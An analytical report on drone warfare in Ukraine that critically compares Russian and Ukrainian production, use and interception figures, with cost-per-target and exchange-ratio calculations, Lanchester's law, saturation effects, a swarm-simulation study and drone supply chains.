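Most published figures for Russian production come from Ukrainian officers and intelligence agencies. They watch Russian industry more closely than most outsiders can, but they have a reason to make the threat look large when they ask allies for money.

Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) reports the most quoted figure. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million drone warheads that year. These figures are one army's account of the other's plans and don't measure output. The drone figure equals 20,000 a day for 365 days, so it may have begun as a daily target multiplied over the year. In December 2025 Syrskyi had given a lower Russian goal of 500,000 a month, or 6 million a year, for front-line units.

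Ukraine's General Staff said in April that Russia's plan for more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026 was 3 million above the previous year (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Russia plans millions of FPV drones*). That implies about 4 million Russian FPV drones in 2025, a figure that does not appear in the report. It is unclear whether the 4 million are drones made or drones planned.

Claims about long-range attack drones are more frequent and harder to reconcile. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine could face 500+ Russian drones a night* cites a source in Ukrainian military intelligence who said in July 2025 that Russia made up to 70 Gerans a day, up from 21 a day in 2024. Reuters' *Ukraine’s top commander says Russia plans big boost in drone production* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Syrskyi said Russia was making 404 "Shaheds" of different kinds a day and aimed to make 1,000. A sixfold rise in six months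 is possible, but the July figure was for one type of drone, while the January figure may include several models and cheap decoys.

In October, Ukrainian intelligence put Russia's order for long-range drones in 2026 at more than 100,000, as Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*. That figure counts drones under contract. Factories making 404 a day all year would finish about 147,000, so the two figures are compatible only if the order is well above 100,000 or the daily rate includes drones outside the order.

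Launch counts offer a partial check on production figures, because a country can launch only the drones it has made or bought. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025) cites two. United24, the Ukrainian president's fundraising initiative, says Russia launched over 100,000 drones in 2025, and the Washington think tank CSIS counted about 15,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined. But 100,000 a year is 274 a day, far above the 70 a day that Ukrainian intelligence gave for mid-2025. United24 probably counts decoys, and perhaps smaller drones too, so part of the rise may come from the difference in definition.

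The table sets the main claims side by side. "Kind" describes what the figure measures, which often differs from the word in the headline.

| Date or period | Country and type | Figure | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukraine, seven companies | about 5,000 | Output | Molloy |
| 2023 | Ukraine, all types | 800,000 | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2024 | Ukraine, all types | 2.2 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
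| 2024 | Ukraine, defence ministry | 1.6 million | Contracts | Bukvy |
| 2024 | Russia, Gerans | 21 a day | Output | Kyiv Independent |
| June 2025 | Ukraine, all types | 4 million a year | Capacity | Kyiv Independent |
| July 2025 | Russia, Gerans | up to 70 a day | Output | Kyiv Independent |
| 2025 | Ukraine, all types | at least 4 million | Output | Euromaidan Press |
| 2025 | Ukraine, FPV | 3 million | Deliveries (forecast of 24 December) | Hubina |
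| 2025 | Russia, FPV | about 4 million | Output or plan, by subtraction | RBC-Ukraine |
| 2025 | Russia, types unclear | over 100,000 | Use (launches) | Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| January 2026 | Ukraine, FPV | over 8 million a year | Capacity | National Security and Defense Council |
| January 2026 | Russia, Shahed types | 404 a day | Output | Reuters |
| April 2026 | Ukraine, all types | nearly 357,000 in the month | Use (missions) | Kyiv Post |
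| 2026 | Ukraine, all types | over 7 million | Plan | Wall |
| 2026 | Russia, FPV | 7.3 million | Plan, according to Ukraine | Kyiv Post |
| 2026 | Ukraine, FPV | 6 to 7 million | Forecast of output | Zakharchenko |
| July 2026 | Ukraine, all types | 10 million a year | Probably a rate or capacity | Struck-Feshchenko |
| July 2026 | Ukraine, all types | 20 million a year | Target | Struck-Feshchenko |
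| 2026 | Russia, long-range | over 100,000 | Contracts, according to Ukraine | Katola |

### Nine thousand drones a day

The most repeated figure for Ukrainian use is 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year. It dates from October 2025, when Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who headed electronic warfare on Ukraine's General Staff, told a conference that Ukraine used "about seven, eight, maybe nine thousand drones per day", as quoted in DroneXL's *Ukraine deploys 9000 drones daily* (2025). The 9,000 figure was the top of his rough range. The total included strike, reconnaissance and logistics drones, according to *Drone war*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.

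DroneXL used an outdated capacity figure when it concluded that Ukraine was using drones faster than it could make them. It multiplied 9,000 drones flown a day by 30 to get 270,000 a month, and compared that with a capacity of 200,000 a month, which was the figure for early 2025. Output for the whole of that year was at least 4 million, or at least 333,000 a month on average. DroneXL also counted every drone flown as used up, although camera drones and heavy bombers usually return.

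By Pavlenko's figures, crews made 2.6 to 3.3 million flights a year, while manufacturers made at least 4 million drones. That leaves 700,000 to 1.4 million drones unaccounted for, or more if crews flew some of them repeatedly.

For FPV drones, deliveries are easier to compare with use, because most of them fly only once. Ukraine's forces received 3 million in 2025, or about 8,200 a day. Yet Syrskyi had said that each army used 4,000 to 5,000 a day, or 1.5 to 1.8 million a year, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025). On these figures, crews did not fly 1.2 to 1.5 million of the FPV drones they received.

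Some of these drones must have been in storage or in transit. A month's supply was about 250,000, and deliveries were rising, so a few weeks' supply would account for a fair part of the gap. Storage cannot explain all of it, because a reserve of more than a million would be strange in an army that was short of drones. OSW estimated in October 2025 that a typical brigade used only several hundred FPV drones a month, fewer than it needed. New pilots crash some drones in training. Crews also reject faulty drones, strip others for parts and lose some to strikes on depots. There is no good published count of any of these.

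Syrskyi's rate may also be too low for the year as a whole. Molloy estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones of all types a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year, which is close to the bottom of Pavlenko's range. Her figure for 2024, about 10,000 a month, is much less plausible. Ukraine's forces received roughly 1.2 million FPV drones that year, or 100,000 a month, so her figure would mean they left nine in ten of them unused.

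The figures may also be exaggerated. Ministers gain from high delivery figures, and manufacturers gain when the government counts every finished drone as usable. Exaggeration probably matters less than the confusion of types and dates, because the delivery figure comes from an agency that pays for what it receives.

Pavlenko's figure isn't comparable with the totals for 2026, because drone use has grown since. Ukrainian crews flew over 304,000 missions in November 2025, about 10,100 a day, and nearly 357,000 in April 2026, about 11,900 a day. At April's rate, they would fly 4.3 million missions a year. Even if every mission used up a drone, that would leave 2.7 million of the planned 7 million drones unaccounted for, and 5.7 million of Zelensky's 10 million.

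The gap has probably narrowed since April. The defence ministry says drones hit more than 257,000 targets in October (Ukrinform, *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей*, 2026). In April the number was a little over 160,000. If crews still needed as many missions per hit as in April, they flew about 570,000 in October, an annual rate of nearly 7 million. If they have become more accurate, as they may have, the true number is lower. Either way, a figure from October 2025 badly understates the use of drones a year later.

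### The 370% headline

On 11 October 2026 the Kyiv Independent published Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The ministry had made a narrower claim, that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same point in 2025 and that deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times the earlier level.

The percentage is too high, because a rise in deliveries from 100 to 370 is an increase of 270%. Molloy makes a larger error in the other direction, describing a 900-fold increase, from 5,000 drones to 4.5 million, as 900% when it is 89,900%.

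The ministry was also describing deliveries through one agency, and these can grow faster than the country's drone production. In 2025 the government was giving brigades 2.5 billion hryvnias a month, about $60 million, to buy their own equipment. If they had spent all of it on $400 FPV drones, they would have bought 150,000 a month that the agency's figures left out, though they bought other things too. Units can now choose drones through DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace that the agency runs. It delivered 200,000 drones in the last five months of 2025 and 485,000 drones and other items in under five months of 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026). When a brigade switches from buying its own drones to using the marketplace, the agency's deliveries rise even if factories make no more drones.

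The web address of the ministry's own press release contains a third figure, that contracts are 300% higher than last year's. This growth rate differs from the 5.5-fold increase because the two are measured against different periods. An increase of 300% over the whole of 2025 means four times as many drones, and 5.5 times the same period of 2025 gives the same total if about 73% of that year's orders had come by then. Nine months is 75% of a year, so the two figures agree well.

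The number of drones contracted also rose much faster than their total value. In the first half of 2026 the agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, twice as much as a year earlier (Ministry of Defence, 2026, *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*). If the number of drones had already risen 5.5-fold by June, the average price would have fallen by nearly two-thirds. More likely, the agency ordered a greater share of cheap FPV drones or signed many of its largest contracts over the summer.

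Despite the bad headline, growth may be very large. The agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If 1.5 to 1.8 million of them had arrived by the end of September, and if the 3.7 ratio holds for FPV drones, it delivered between 5.5 and 6.7 million in the first nine months of 2026. Ukraine would then comfortably exceed its plan for the year, and Zelensky's 10 million would look optimistic but no longer absurd. Both the nine-month figure for 2025 and the ratio for FPV drones are guesses, which the ministry could check by publishing the number of drones.

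### What counts as a lost drone

Loss claims have the same trouble with definitions, and they are harder to interpret because an FPV drone is destroyed even when it succeeds. Neither army counts an FPV drone that blows up a truck as a loss. When a jammer brings one down in a field, the defenders may claim a kill while the drone's own side records a mission. A heavy bomber is meant to fly repeated missions, so one that gunners shoot down is a loss in the ordinary sense.

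The estimate in RUSI's *War in Ukraine* that Russian forces were taking down about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month means little today. It dates from earlier in the war, when reusable camera drones made up more of the fleet. By April 2026, Ukrainian drones were flying more than 10,000 missions a day.

Decoys distort the count too. OSW reports Ukrainian figures for the week to 7 October 2025, when Russia launched 1,389 attack drones and imitations and Ukraine said it had neutralised 1,083 of them, or 78%. The remaining 306 are consistent with the report that about 300 drones hit targets. "Neutralised" covers drones sent astray by jamming as well as those shot down by gunners. If 500 of the 1,389 were decoys (an invented number) and all of them came down harmlessly, Ukraine would have stopped 583 of 889 armed drones, or 66%. The number of hits would be the same, so it is a better measure of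 the damage than the percentage.

UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that the military has already received twice* (2026) reports Ukraine's claim to have shot down a record 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026. Most of these must have been smaller drones, such as reconnaissance drones, because at 404 a day Russia would have made only about 12,500 long-range drones that month. The total therefore doesn't show that Ukraine nearly destroyed the Shahed fleet. In May, Ukrainian drone operators brought down about 4,000 Shahed-type drones.

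An army can also lose drones before anyone flies them. Syrskyi said that Russia used 18% fewer FPV drones in February 2026, probably because Ukraine had struck Russian drone storage sites (Militarnyi, 2026, *Syrskyi*). Use fell without any reported fall in output, so a production total alone would not have shown the change.

### Which figures to trust

The better figures come from people who had to count drones for another purpose. Ukraine's procurement agency has to pay for the drones it receives, and air defence crews have to track long-range drones to shoot at them. Ukrainian drone units log their hits in DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, and staff at Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, check them. These checked records are a stronger basis than a commander's estimate, but units have a reason to report every hit they can because hits earn them points to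 spend on extra equipment.

Each count supports a different conclusion. The 2 million verified hits in 2026 show that Ukraine flew drones by the million that year, but one drone can hit several targets and several drones can hit the same one. Deliveries are the closest measure of the replacement rate, although they include drones that arrive faulty. Launch counts for long-range drones give a rough minimum for what a country makes or buys. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) reports that the French analyst Clément Molin compared Russian and Ukrainian official statements and found that Ukraine was launching 237 long-range drones a day into Russia. In August Zelensky gave an average of 300 a day, which Militarnyi called production in its text and launches in its headline. Either reading is plausible because 300 is close to Molin's figure.

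There is no comparable check on Russian FPV production. The figure of about 4 million for 2025 is believable because it is close to Ukraine's total and because Syrskyi said at the time that the two armies were using similar numbers. The 7.3 million planned for 2026 is less certain. In June Syrskyi said that Ukraine had 1.5 FPV drones at the front for every Russian one, which is hard to reconcile with that plan unless Russia was falling short of it, losing drones in depots or storing many of them.

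A cautious estimate of Ukraine's FPV supply in 2025 is 250,000 drones delivered a month, of which crews flew perhaps 120,000 to 150,000. The number flown is a much better guide than production capacity for 2025 or 2026 to how long units could have held a stretch of front, because it excludes drones that were broken, in transit or in a warehouse.

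## Cost per target and the contest between numbers and quality

A weapon's price is a poor guide to what an army pays to hit something, because many weapons never reach their targets. Cost per target is the total spent for each target destroyed, counting the weapons that fail. If a crew sends identical drones one after another until one succeeds, the average is:

cost per target = unit cost / chance of success

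A crew that succeeds one time in five needs five drones on average, so a $400 drone costs it $2,000 per target.

### What better guidance is worth

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) found that AI-assisted terminal guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, puts the price of one Ukrainian guidance module at $300. The table uses the midpoint of each CSIS range.

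| | FPV drone | FPV drone with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $400 | $700 |
| Chance of reaching the target | 15% | 75% |
| Average cost per arrival | $2,670 | $930 |
| Arrivals per 100 flights | 15 | 75 |
| Drones needed for a 90% chance of at least one arrival | 15 | 2 |
| Cost of those drones | $6,000 | $1,400 |

The guidance module raises the cost of each drone by 75% but cuts the cost per arrival by about 65%. It would pay for itself even if it raised the arrival rate only from 15% to 27%. It may also cost less than $300, since its maker, The Fourth Law, gave CSIS a price of $50 to $100.

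The CSIS figures come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Front-line operators put the success rate of most FPV missions at 10 to 15%. The study's summary gives the 70 to 80% figure without the number of flights or the jamming conditions, so the higher figure is an informed estimate. It may also be too high, because some of the people interviewed sell guidance modules.

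The same operators said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. A pilot who succeeds 40% of the time with a plain $400 drone spends $1,000 per arrival, only slightly more than with the guided one. At 50%, the plain drone is cheaper, costing $800 per arrival. At these prices, guidance saves a lot of money for average pilots and almost none for the best.

A drone can reach its target without destroying it. According to CSIS, guided drones land within a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but may miss its weak points. One of the most widely used systems can disable a tank without destroying it, whereas a good pilot aims for the hatch. But getting a guided drone to its target costs about 35% as much as getting an unguided one there, so guidance still lowers the cost per destroyed target unless the guided drones that arrive are less than 35% as likely as unguided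 ones to destroy what they hit.

Newer data allow only a rough check of the CSIS rates. Steckler's paper, from August 2026, repeats them without remeasuring them. Military Times (2026) reports that Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, which is one hit for every three or four flights if Pavlenko's estimate of daily use is right. Ukraine's counts for April 2026 give almost one target for every two missions.

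These ratios combine different kinds of flights. Reconnaissance flights attack nothing and lower the average, while a heavy bomber can hit several targets in one flight and raise it. The ratios therefore do not show how often an FPV drone succeeds or how much guidance helps. But a force that averages nearly one hit for every two flights of all kinds probably has an FPV success rate above 15%.

DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist, reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces spend $878 in materiel per kill, enough to buy two $400 drones. Either their crews succeed far more than 15% of the time, which is plausible for a force that attracts good pilots, or the figure leaves out many of the drones that missed.

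### The exchange ratio in air defence

The exchange ratio compares what one side spends or loses with what it makes the other side spend or lose. The starkest examples come from air defence. Air Force Times calculates that Ukraine spends about 85 times as much as Russia each time it fires a Patriot missile at a $35,000 Shahed drone.

Interceptor drones reverse the cost ratio. The Ukrainian Sting costs about $2,500, according to Just Security. Air Force Times puts interceptor drones generally at $3,000 to $5,000, with an average success rate above 60%. The table uses a 60% success rate for the drones and a generous 100% for the missiles. NASAMS is a Norwegian-American air defence system with smaller missiles than the Patriot's.

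| Defender's weapon | Price | Cost per Shahed stopped | Spent per $1 of Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | $4,200 | $0.12 |
| Interceptor drone, top price | $5,000 | $8,300 | $0.24 |
| NASAMS missile | $1 million | $1 million | $29 |
| Patriot missile | $3 million | $3 million | $86 |

One night in March 2026, a two-person crew brought down 23 Shaheds with Sting interceptors, a Ukrainian record. At $35,000 each, the drones Russia lost were worth about $805,000. With a 60% success rate, the crew would have used about 38 interceptors, worth $96,000.

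Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives a smaller ratio, saying that stopping a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs over 25 times less than with a Western missile. Twenty-five times $4,200 is about $105,000, far below the price of either missile in the table. The council may have had a cheaper missile in mind or included radars and crews in the cost of the drone.

The price of a Shahed is the least reliable number in these calculations. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russia paid Iran over $370,000 per drone in 2022, then $193,000 each in an order of 6,000, and that Russia's own factory has since cut the cost to about $70,000. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that writers repeat a range of $20,000 to $50,000 with little evidence for it. The estimates it traces include a missile expert's $20,000 to $30,000 and a British analyst's $80,000, which was based on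 inspecting the parts of a captured drone. The Kyiv Independent adds that the figure depends on whether one counts what Russia paid for a drone or what it would pay to replace it.

The objection is fair, but it changes only how much more one side spends than the other. If a Shahed costs $20,000, Ukraine spends 150 times as much as Russia when it fires a Patriot at one, and if it costs $80,000, about 38 times as much. An interceptor drone costs less than a Shahed at either price. Decoys could do more to reduce that advantage. If Russia can build a decoy for $4,000 (a hypothetical price), the interceptor costs as much as the decoy it destroys.

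### How much interceptors did in 2026

By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, according to Just Security. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Receive Twice as Many Interceptor Drones in 2026* (2026) reports that the army received twice as many in the first four months of the year as in all of 2025. If the army had received all 100,000 interceptors that factories made in 2025, deliveries in early 2026 would have averaged about 1,700 a day, more than the reported output. Either output grew quickly in the spring or many of the interceptors made in 2025 had not reached units by the end of that year.

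Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko of the Air Force said in February that interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the Russian drones destroyed, the most quoted figure for their share (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). A researcher quoted by dev.ua says the usual range of 20 to 33% is a share of all the drones that enter Ukrainian airspace, including those that get through. Gwara Media (2026) reports that interceptors destroyed over 1,500 drones in February, which is 30% of the researcher's round figure of 5,000 detected. If the researcher is right and Ukraine stopped 80% of the drones it detected, interceptors brought down about 38% of those destroyed.

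The share was much higher around Kyiv, at 70% of Shaheds downed in February. It also seems to have risen nationally. Defence minister Fedorov told journalists that it had doubled in four months, according to UNITED24 Media.

Some claims about interceptor drones go too far. Ukraine claimed to have downed 33,000 drones in March, 22 times February's figure, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gets more interceptor drones in four months* (2026) credits interceptors with all of them. But *A war of drones* found that interceptor crews flew only about 55% more sorties in March than in February. Either other weapons brought down many of the 33,000, or February's figure left out small front-line drones.

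Later evidence mostly covers individual interceptor models. Levytska's *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones intercept more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones* (2026) gives that total for the period between January and 23 April. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) credits another model, the Bullet, with 1,200 in the month to late November. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys and 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds. If November was similar, the Bullet accounted for about a sixth of interceptions in these two categories.

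Jet-powered drones, which fly at up to 650 kilometres an hour, have made the defence more expensive. Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of parliament's defence committee, said that designing an interceptor to catch them was possible but that producing it cheaply in large numbers was a major hurdle (New Voice of Ukraine, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026). Ukraine also sends F-16 and Mirage fighters after them (Murdoch, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, 2026). The figure of $4,200 per Shahed therefore applies only to the slower, propeller-driven kind.

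Ukraine has still improved quickly. It was stopping 55% of the jet drones in late September, according to Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. The rate was nearly 60% a month later and 80% by early December, by Fenbert's account. In one week of late November, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, Ukraine failed to stop 255 jet drones, or 23%, and about 70 other drones, or 9%. Russia must therefore have launched about 1,100 jet drones and 800 others. Jet drones made up nearly 60% of the launches and almost 80% of the drones that got past the defences.

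### What the ratio leaves out

An interceptor can be worth firing even at a bad exchange ratio, when it costs far more than the drone it destroys. Suppose a Shahed has a 20% chance of destroying a transformer worth $50 million (both figures are invented). The expected loss is $10 million, so a $3 million missile is worth firing if nothing cheaper is within reach, regardless of the drone's $35,000 price.

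A Patriot missile's price in dollars does not reflect the value of saving it for a later target. Ukraine has too few Patriots, and it needs them for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot stop. A Patriot fired at a Shahed may leave a power station undefended against a ballistic missile the following week.

Cost comparisons also depend on each side's budget. Just Security estimates that Ukraine spends about 40% of its GDP on its military and Russia 7.5%, yet Ukraine's total is less than half of Russia's. If it is half, each dollar spent takes up twice as large a share of Ukraine's military budget as of Russia's. Adjusted for this, the Sting's cost per dollar of Shahed rises from 12 cents to 24 cents, still a clear advantage, while the Patriot's rises from $86 to $172. Allies pay for much of Ukraine's air defence, which eases the strain on its budget but does not increase the supply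 of missiles.

Russia can also gain from drones that hit nothing. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* argues that a drone campaign can work by making defence more expensive, widening the area that needs protection and keeping people under constant alert. If that is Russia's aim, cost per target understates what Russia gets for its money. The argument is hard to test, because for months a campaign that fails to hit its targets looks much like one that succeeds by exhausting the defender.

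A cheap weapon can cost a lot per target hit if it often misses. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* calls the Shahed the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal, although it hit its target less than 10% of the time. At $35,000 each, that is more than $350,000 per hit. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* found that the hit rate later rose to nearly 20%, which lowers the cost to about $175,000 per hit.

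A Shahed carries only about 40 kilograms of explosive. If a target needs four hits and 5% of the drones get through, destroying it takes 80 drones, which cost $2.8 million at $35,000 each. A $1 million cruise missile that destroyed the same target 80% of the time would cost $1.25 million per target. The four hits and the missile's success rate are invented, but the comparison shows why the Shahed is a better bargain against a warehouse than against a reinforced bunker.

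A drone's success rate also changes while its price stays the same. The FP-1, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, surprised Russian air defences when it appeared in late 2024. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline in its success, followed by signs of recovery. If a drone's success rate falls from 40% to 10% at a constant price, its cost per target quadruples.

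### Lanchester's square law

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off when two forces shoot at each other. Let A and B be the sizes of the forces, and let a and b be the rates at which one member of each destroys enemies. If everyone can aim at everyone, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are still shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

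Therefore aA² and bB² shrink at the same rate, 2abAB, and the difference between them never changes. The side with the larger value wins, so each side's strength depends on the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of its numbers.

Under Lanchester's square law, if 100 tanks fight 50 equally good ones until all 50 are destroyed, √(100² − 50²), or about 87, of the larger force survive. The larger force therefore loses about 13 tanks. To fight evenly, the smaller force would need tanks four times as effective, although it is only outnumbered two to one. People often cite the law to argue for buying many cheap weapons instead of a few good ones.

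Lanchester's model fits one-way drones badly. Numbers count twice in the model because a tank that survives the first minute also fires in the second, but an FPV drone can strike only once. If a side launches N drones and each has a chance p of getting through, an average of N × p will arrive, so doubling either N or p doubles the arrivals.

A one-way drone that costs 1.75 times as much needs to be only 1.75 times as effective to be worth buying, whereas the square law would require it to be about three times as effective. For $2.8 million, an army can buy 7,000 plain drones or 4,000 guided ones. At the CSIS rates, 1,050 of the plain drones would arrive, compared with 3,000 of the guided ones, which is 2.9 times as many. If the square law applied, the guided force would be only about 1.6 times as strong, because the law squares the number of drones.

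The square law may still describe other parts of the drone war. Crews survive the loss of their drones and keep launching, so two groups of crews hunting each other are closer to Lanchester's tanks. Heavy bomber drones also return and attack again.

### Saturation

Numbers can matter more than this simple multiplication suggests when the enemy can stop only a limited number of drones in one raid. Suppose the limit is 40 and the attacker sends Shaheds that cost $35,000 each. If 40 come, none gets through. If 50 come, 10 get through, at a cost of $175,000 each. If 100 come, 60 get through and the cost falls to about $58,000 each. The attacker therefore has good reason to send its drones all at once.

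According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia raised its drone launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, while accepting losses that often exceeded 75%.

Larger drone raids on Ukraine have not always had higher hit rates, which suggests that size alone does not overwhelm defences. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, found that in some of the largest raids, especially those deep into Ukraine, only 5% of the drones hit, or 8% if decoys are excluded. On days with 100 to 200 drones the rate was 40 to 50%, and on 9 August 2025 it reached 66%.

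A likely reason is that the limit applies to one place at one time. Five hundred drones that cross the whole country over ten hours may not exceed what any one city's defenders can handle, and a long flight gives more crews a chance to shoot. A hundred drones sent at one town near the border within an hour may overwhelm its defenders. The mix of decoys and the choice of targets also vary between raids, so the daily rates do not show how much each factor matters.

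Interceptor drones cheaply raise the number of attacking drones a defender can stop. A Patriot battery can fire only the missiles it has, but a city can add dozens of interceptor crews if it can find the people. The attacker must then send more drones before any get through.

### A simulated battle between swarms

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) uses computer simulations to look for the point at which a defence breaks. In one scenario, a red swarm flies at a valuable target and a blue swarm tries to intercept it. Every drone is armed and fires at the nearest enemy, with a chance of a kill that depends on distance and rate of fire. The researchers simulated combinations of 30 to 400 defenders and 50 to 100 attackers with different weapons, and averaged the results over five starting positions for each combination.

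In a sample battle with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers destroyed every defender and the target. Their only advantage was a rule that made them fly around the defenders, who had no such rule. Across all the runs, the share of attackers that survived fell from nearly all to nearly none as the number of defenders passed a critical value. The researchers call this value the effective size of the attacking swarm, and found that:

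effective size ≈ A × (number of attackers) × (attackers' rate of fire / defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The factor A falls as the range of the defenders' weapons grows. If that range is too short, A becomes 10 to 100 times larger, so a defence of very short-range drones fails almost regardless of how many there are.

Numbers count for more than rate of fire in this formula. Twice as many attackers require twice as many defenders, but doubling the defenders' rate of fire cuts the number needed by only about a third. The square law would give an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.6, so the simulated drones behave much like Lanchester's tanks, as expected of drones that can fire repeatedly. For drones that each destroy at most one enemy, the exponent would probably be closer to 1 and quality would be worth more.

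The paper gives a planning example with 50 attackers and two possible types of defending drone. One fires twice as fast as the attackers but has two-thirds of their range, and the other matches them on both. The planner should buy about twice the effective size. The formula gives roughly 99 of the fast-firing drones or 83 of the longer-range ones, so the fast-firing drone is the better purchase only if it costs less than about 83% as much as the other.

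The break is less abrupt than "breaking point" suggests. On Clark and colleagues' fitted curve, about a fifth of the attackers still survive when the defenders number twice the effective size, which may be too many if the target is a power station. They say that testing the simulated flight and weapons against real hardware is a separate task, so the exponent describes only their model so far.

### The V-1 and the V-2

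Germany ran an early version of this contest in 1944 and 1945. The V-1 was a simple, pilotless flying bomb that fighters and guns could shoot down. The V-2 was a ballistic rocket that no defence could stop in flight. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, Germany launched over 9,500 V-1s at Britain and about 3,000 V-2s, Britain's interception rate for the V-1 rose from 60% to 90%, and each V-2 cost a hundred times as much as a V-1.

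The estimate that a V-2 cost 100 times as much as a V-1 is probably too high. Commonly quoted German prices are about 5,000 reichsmarks for a V-1 and 50,000 to 100,000 for a V-2, depending on the date, which makes the V-2 10 to 20 times as expensive. The lower ratio changes the comparison of cost per arrival. When the British intercepted 60% of V-1s, Germany had to launch an average of 2.5 for each one that arrived, and at 90% it had to launch 10. If a V-2 cost as much as 100 V-1s, the V-1 was still ten times cheaper per arrival at 90% interception. If a V-2 cost as much as 10 to 20 V-1s, the V-1 was at most twice as cheap at that rate, and may have had no advantage.

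These calculations leave out launch failures for both weapons. They also leave out the guns and fighters that Britain had to commit against the V-1, a diversion that counts in favour of the cheaper weapon. The essay presents the V-2 as proof that Germany should have bought numbers instead of technology. Its case is strong for the summer of 1944, when more than a third of the V-1s were getting through, but much weaker once the defence was stopping nine in ten. The essay concedes that neither weapon affected the outcome of the war.

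## How cheap drones change the link between industry and military power

An army that relies on missiles, fighters and tanks fights mostly with weapons that earlier governments bought, plus whatever a few specialised plants can add. FPV drones require neither an existing arsenal nor specialised plants. Some therefore argue that, with cheap drones, military power depends more on a country's ordinary manufacturing capacity than on the weapons it has accumulated.

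The thesis depends on four claims: that manufacturers can build drones from commercial parts, that output can grow quickly from a small base, that factory capacity turns into weapons at the front, and that other states, especially rich ones, can repeat what Ukraine did. The evidence is strongest for fast growth and weakest for rich states' ability to copy Ukraine.

### Commercial parts and Chinese factories

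An FPV drone is close to a hobbyist's racing drone with an explosive charge attached. Its motors, battery cells, cameras and circuit boards are cheap because they come largely from factories, mostly in China, that developed to supply consumers. According to Steckler, Chinese firms hold over 80% of the global market for commercial drones and 90% of the American one.

Ukraine began the war almost wholly dependent on imported drones. It imported about 530,000 in 2022, 97% of them from China, according to *Building the Arsenal*, a study by the Ukrainian research group Snake Island Institute and an industry association. In 2023 Ukraine reportedly bought 60% of all the Mavic quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI.

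China has since restricted this trade. From September 2023 it required export licences for engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment, and a year later it extended the controls to motors, flight controllers and frames. Parts kept arriving, but more slowly and at higher prices. Of the 30 Ukrainian manufacturers the institute surveyed, 29 still imported parts from China and 12 reported delays.

Customs data suggest a rapid escape from this dependence. Nearly 90% of Ukraine's imported drone parts came directly from China at the start of 2024, and about 38% in the first half of 2025. The share fell to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, according to Kullab (2026), in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?*

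The real decline is smaller, because many parts recorded as Polish or Czech very likely came from Chinese factories, according to Kullab. The data also look incomplete. Ukraine recorded $135 million of imported drone parts in 2024, or about $62 for each of the 2.2 million drones it made that year. A $400 drone with foreign motors, battery cells and camera must contain more than $62 of imported parts, so many parts probably crossed the border in other customs categories.

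The 38% figure for Chinese components in Ukrainian drones is a share of imports, though Defence24, a Polish defence news site, gives it as a share of the drones' components. In June 2026 industry representatives told RBC-Ukraine that Chinese parts could still make up as much as 40% at some companies.

Dependence varies greatly from part to part. The percentages below come from the Snake Island Institute, as reported by Militarnyi and Euromaidan Press, so the two reports are not independent.

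| Part | Share made in Ukraine | What Ukraine still imports |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and housings | 85% | Carbon fibre |
| Control radios | 50–70% | Radio chips, complex circuit boards |
| Flight controllers | up to 25% | Chips, including one made only in China |
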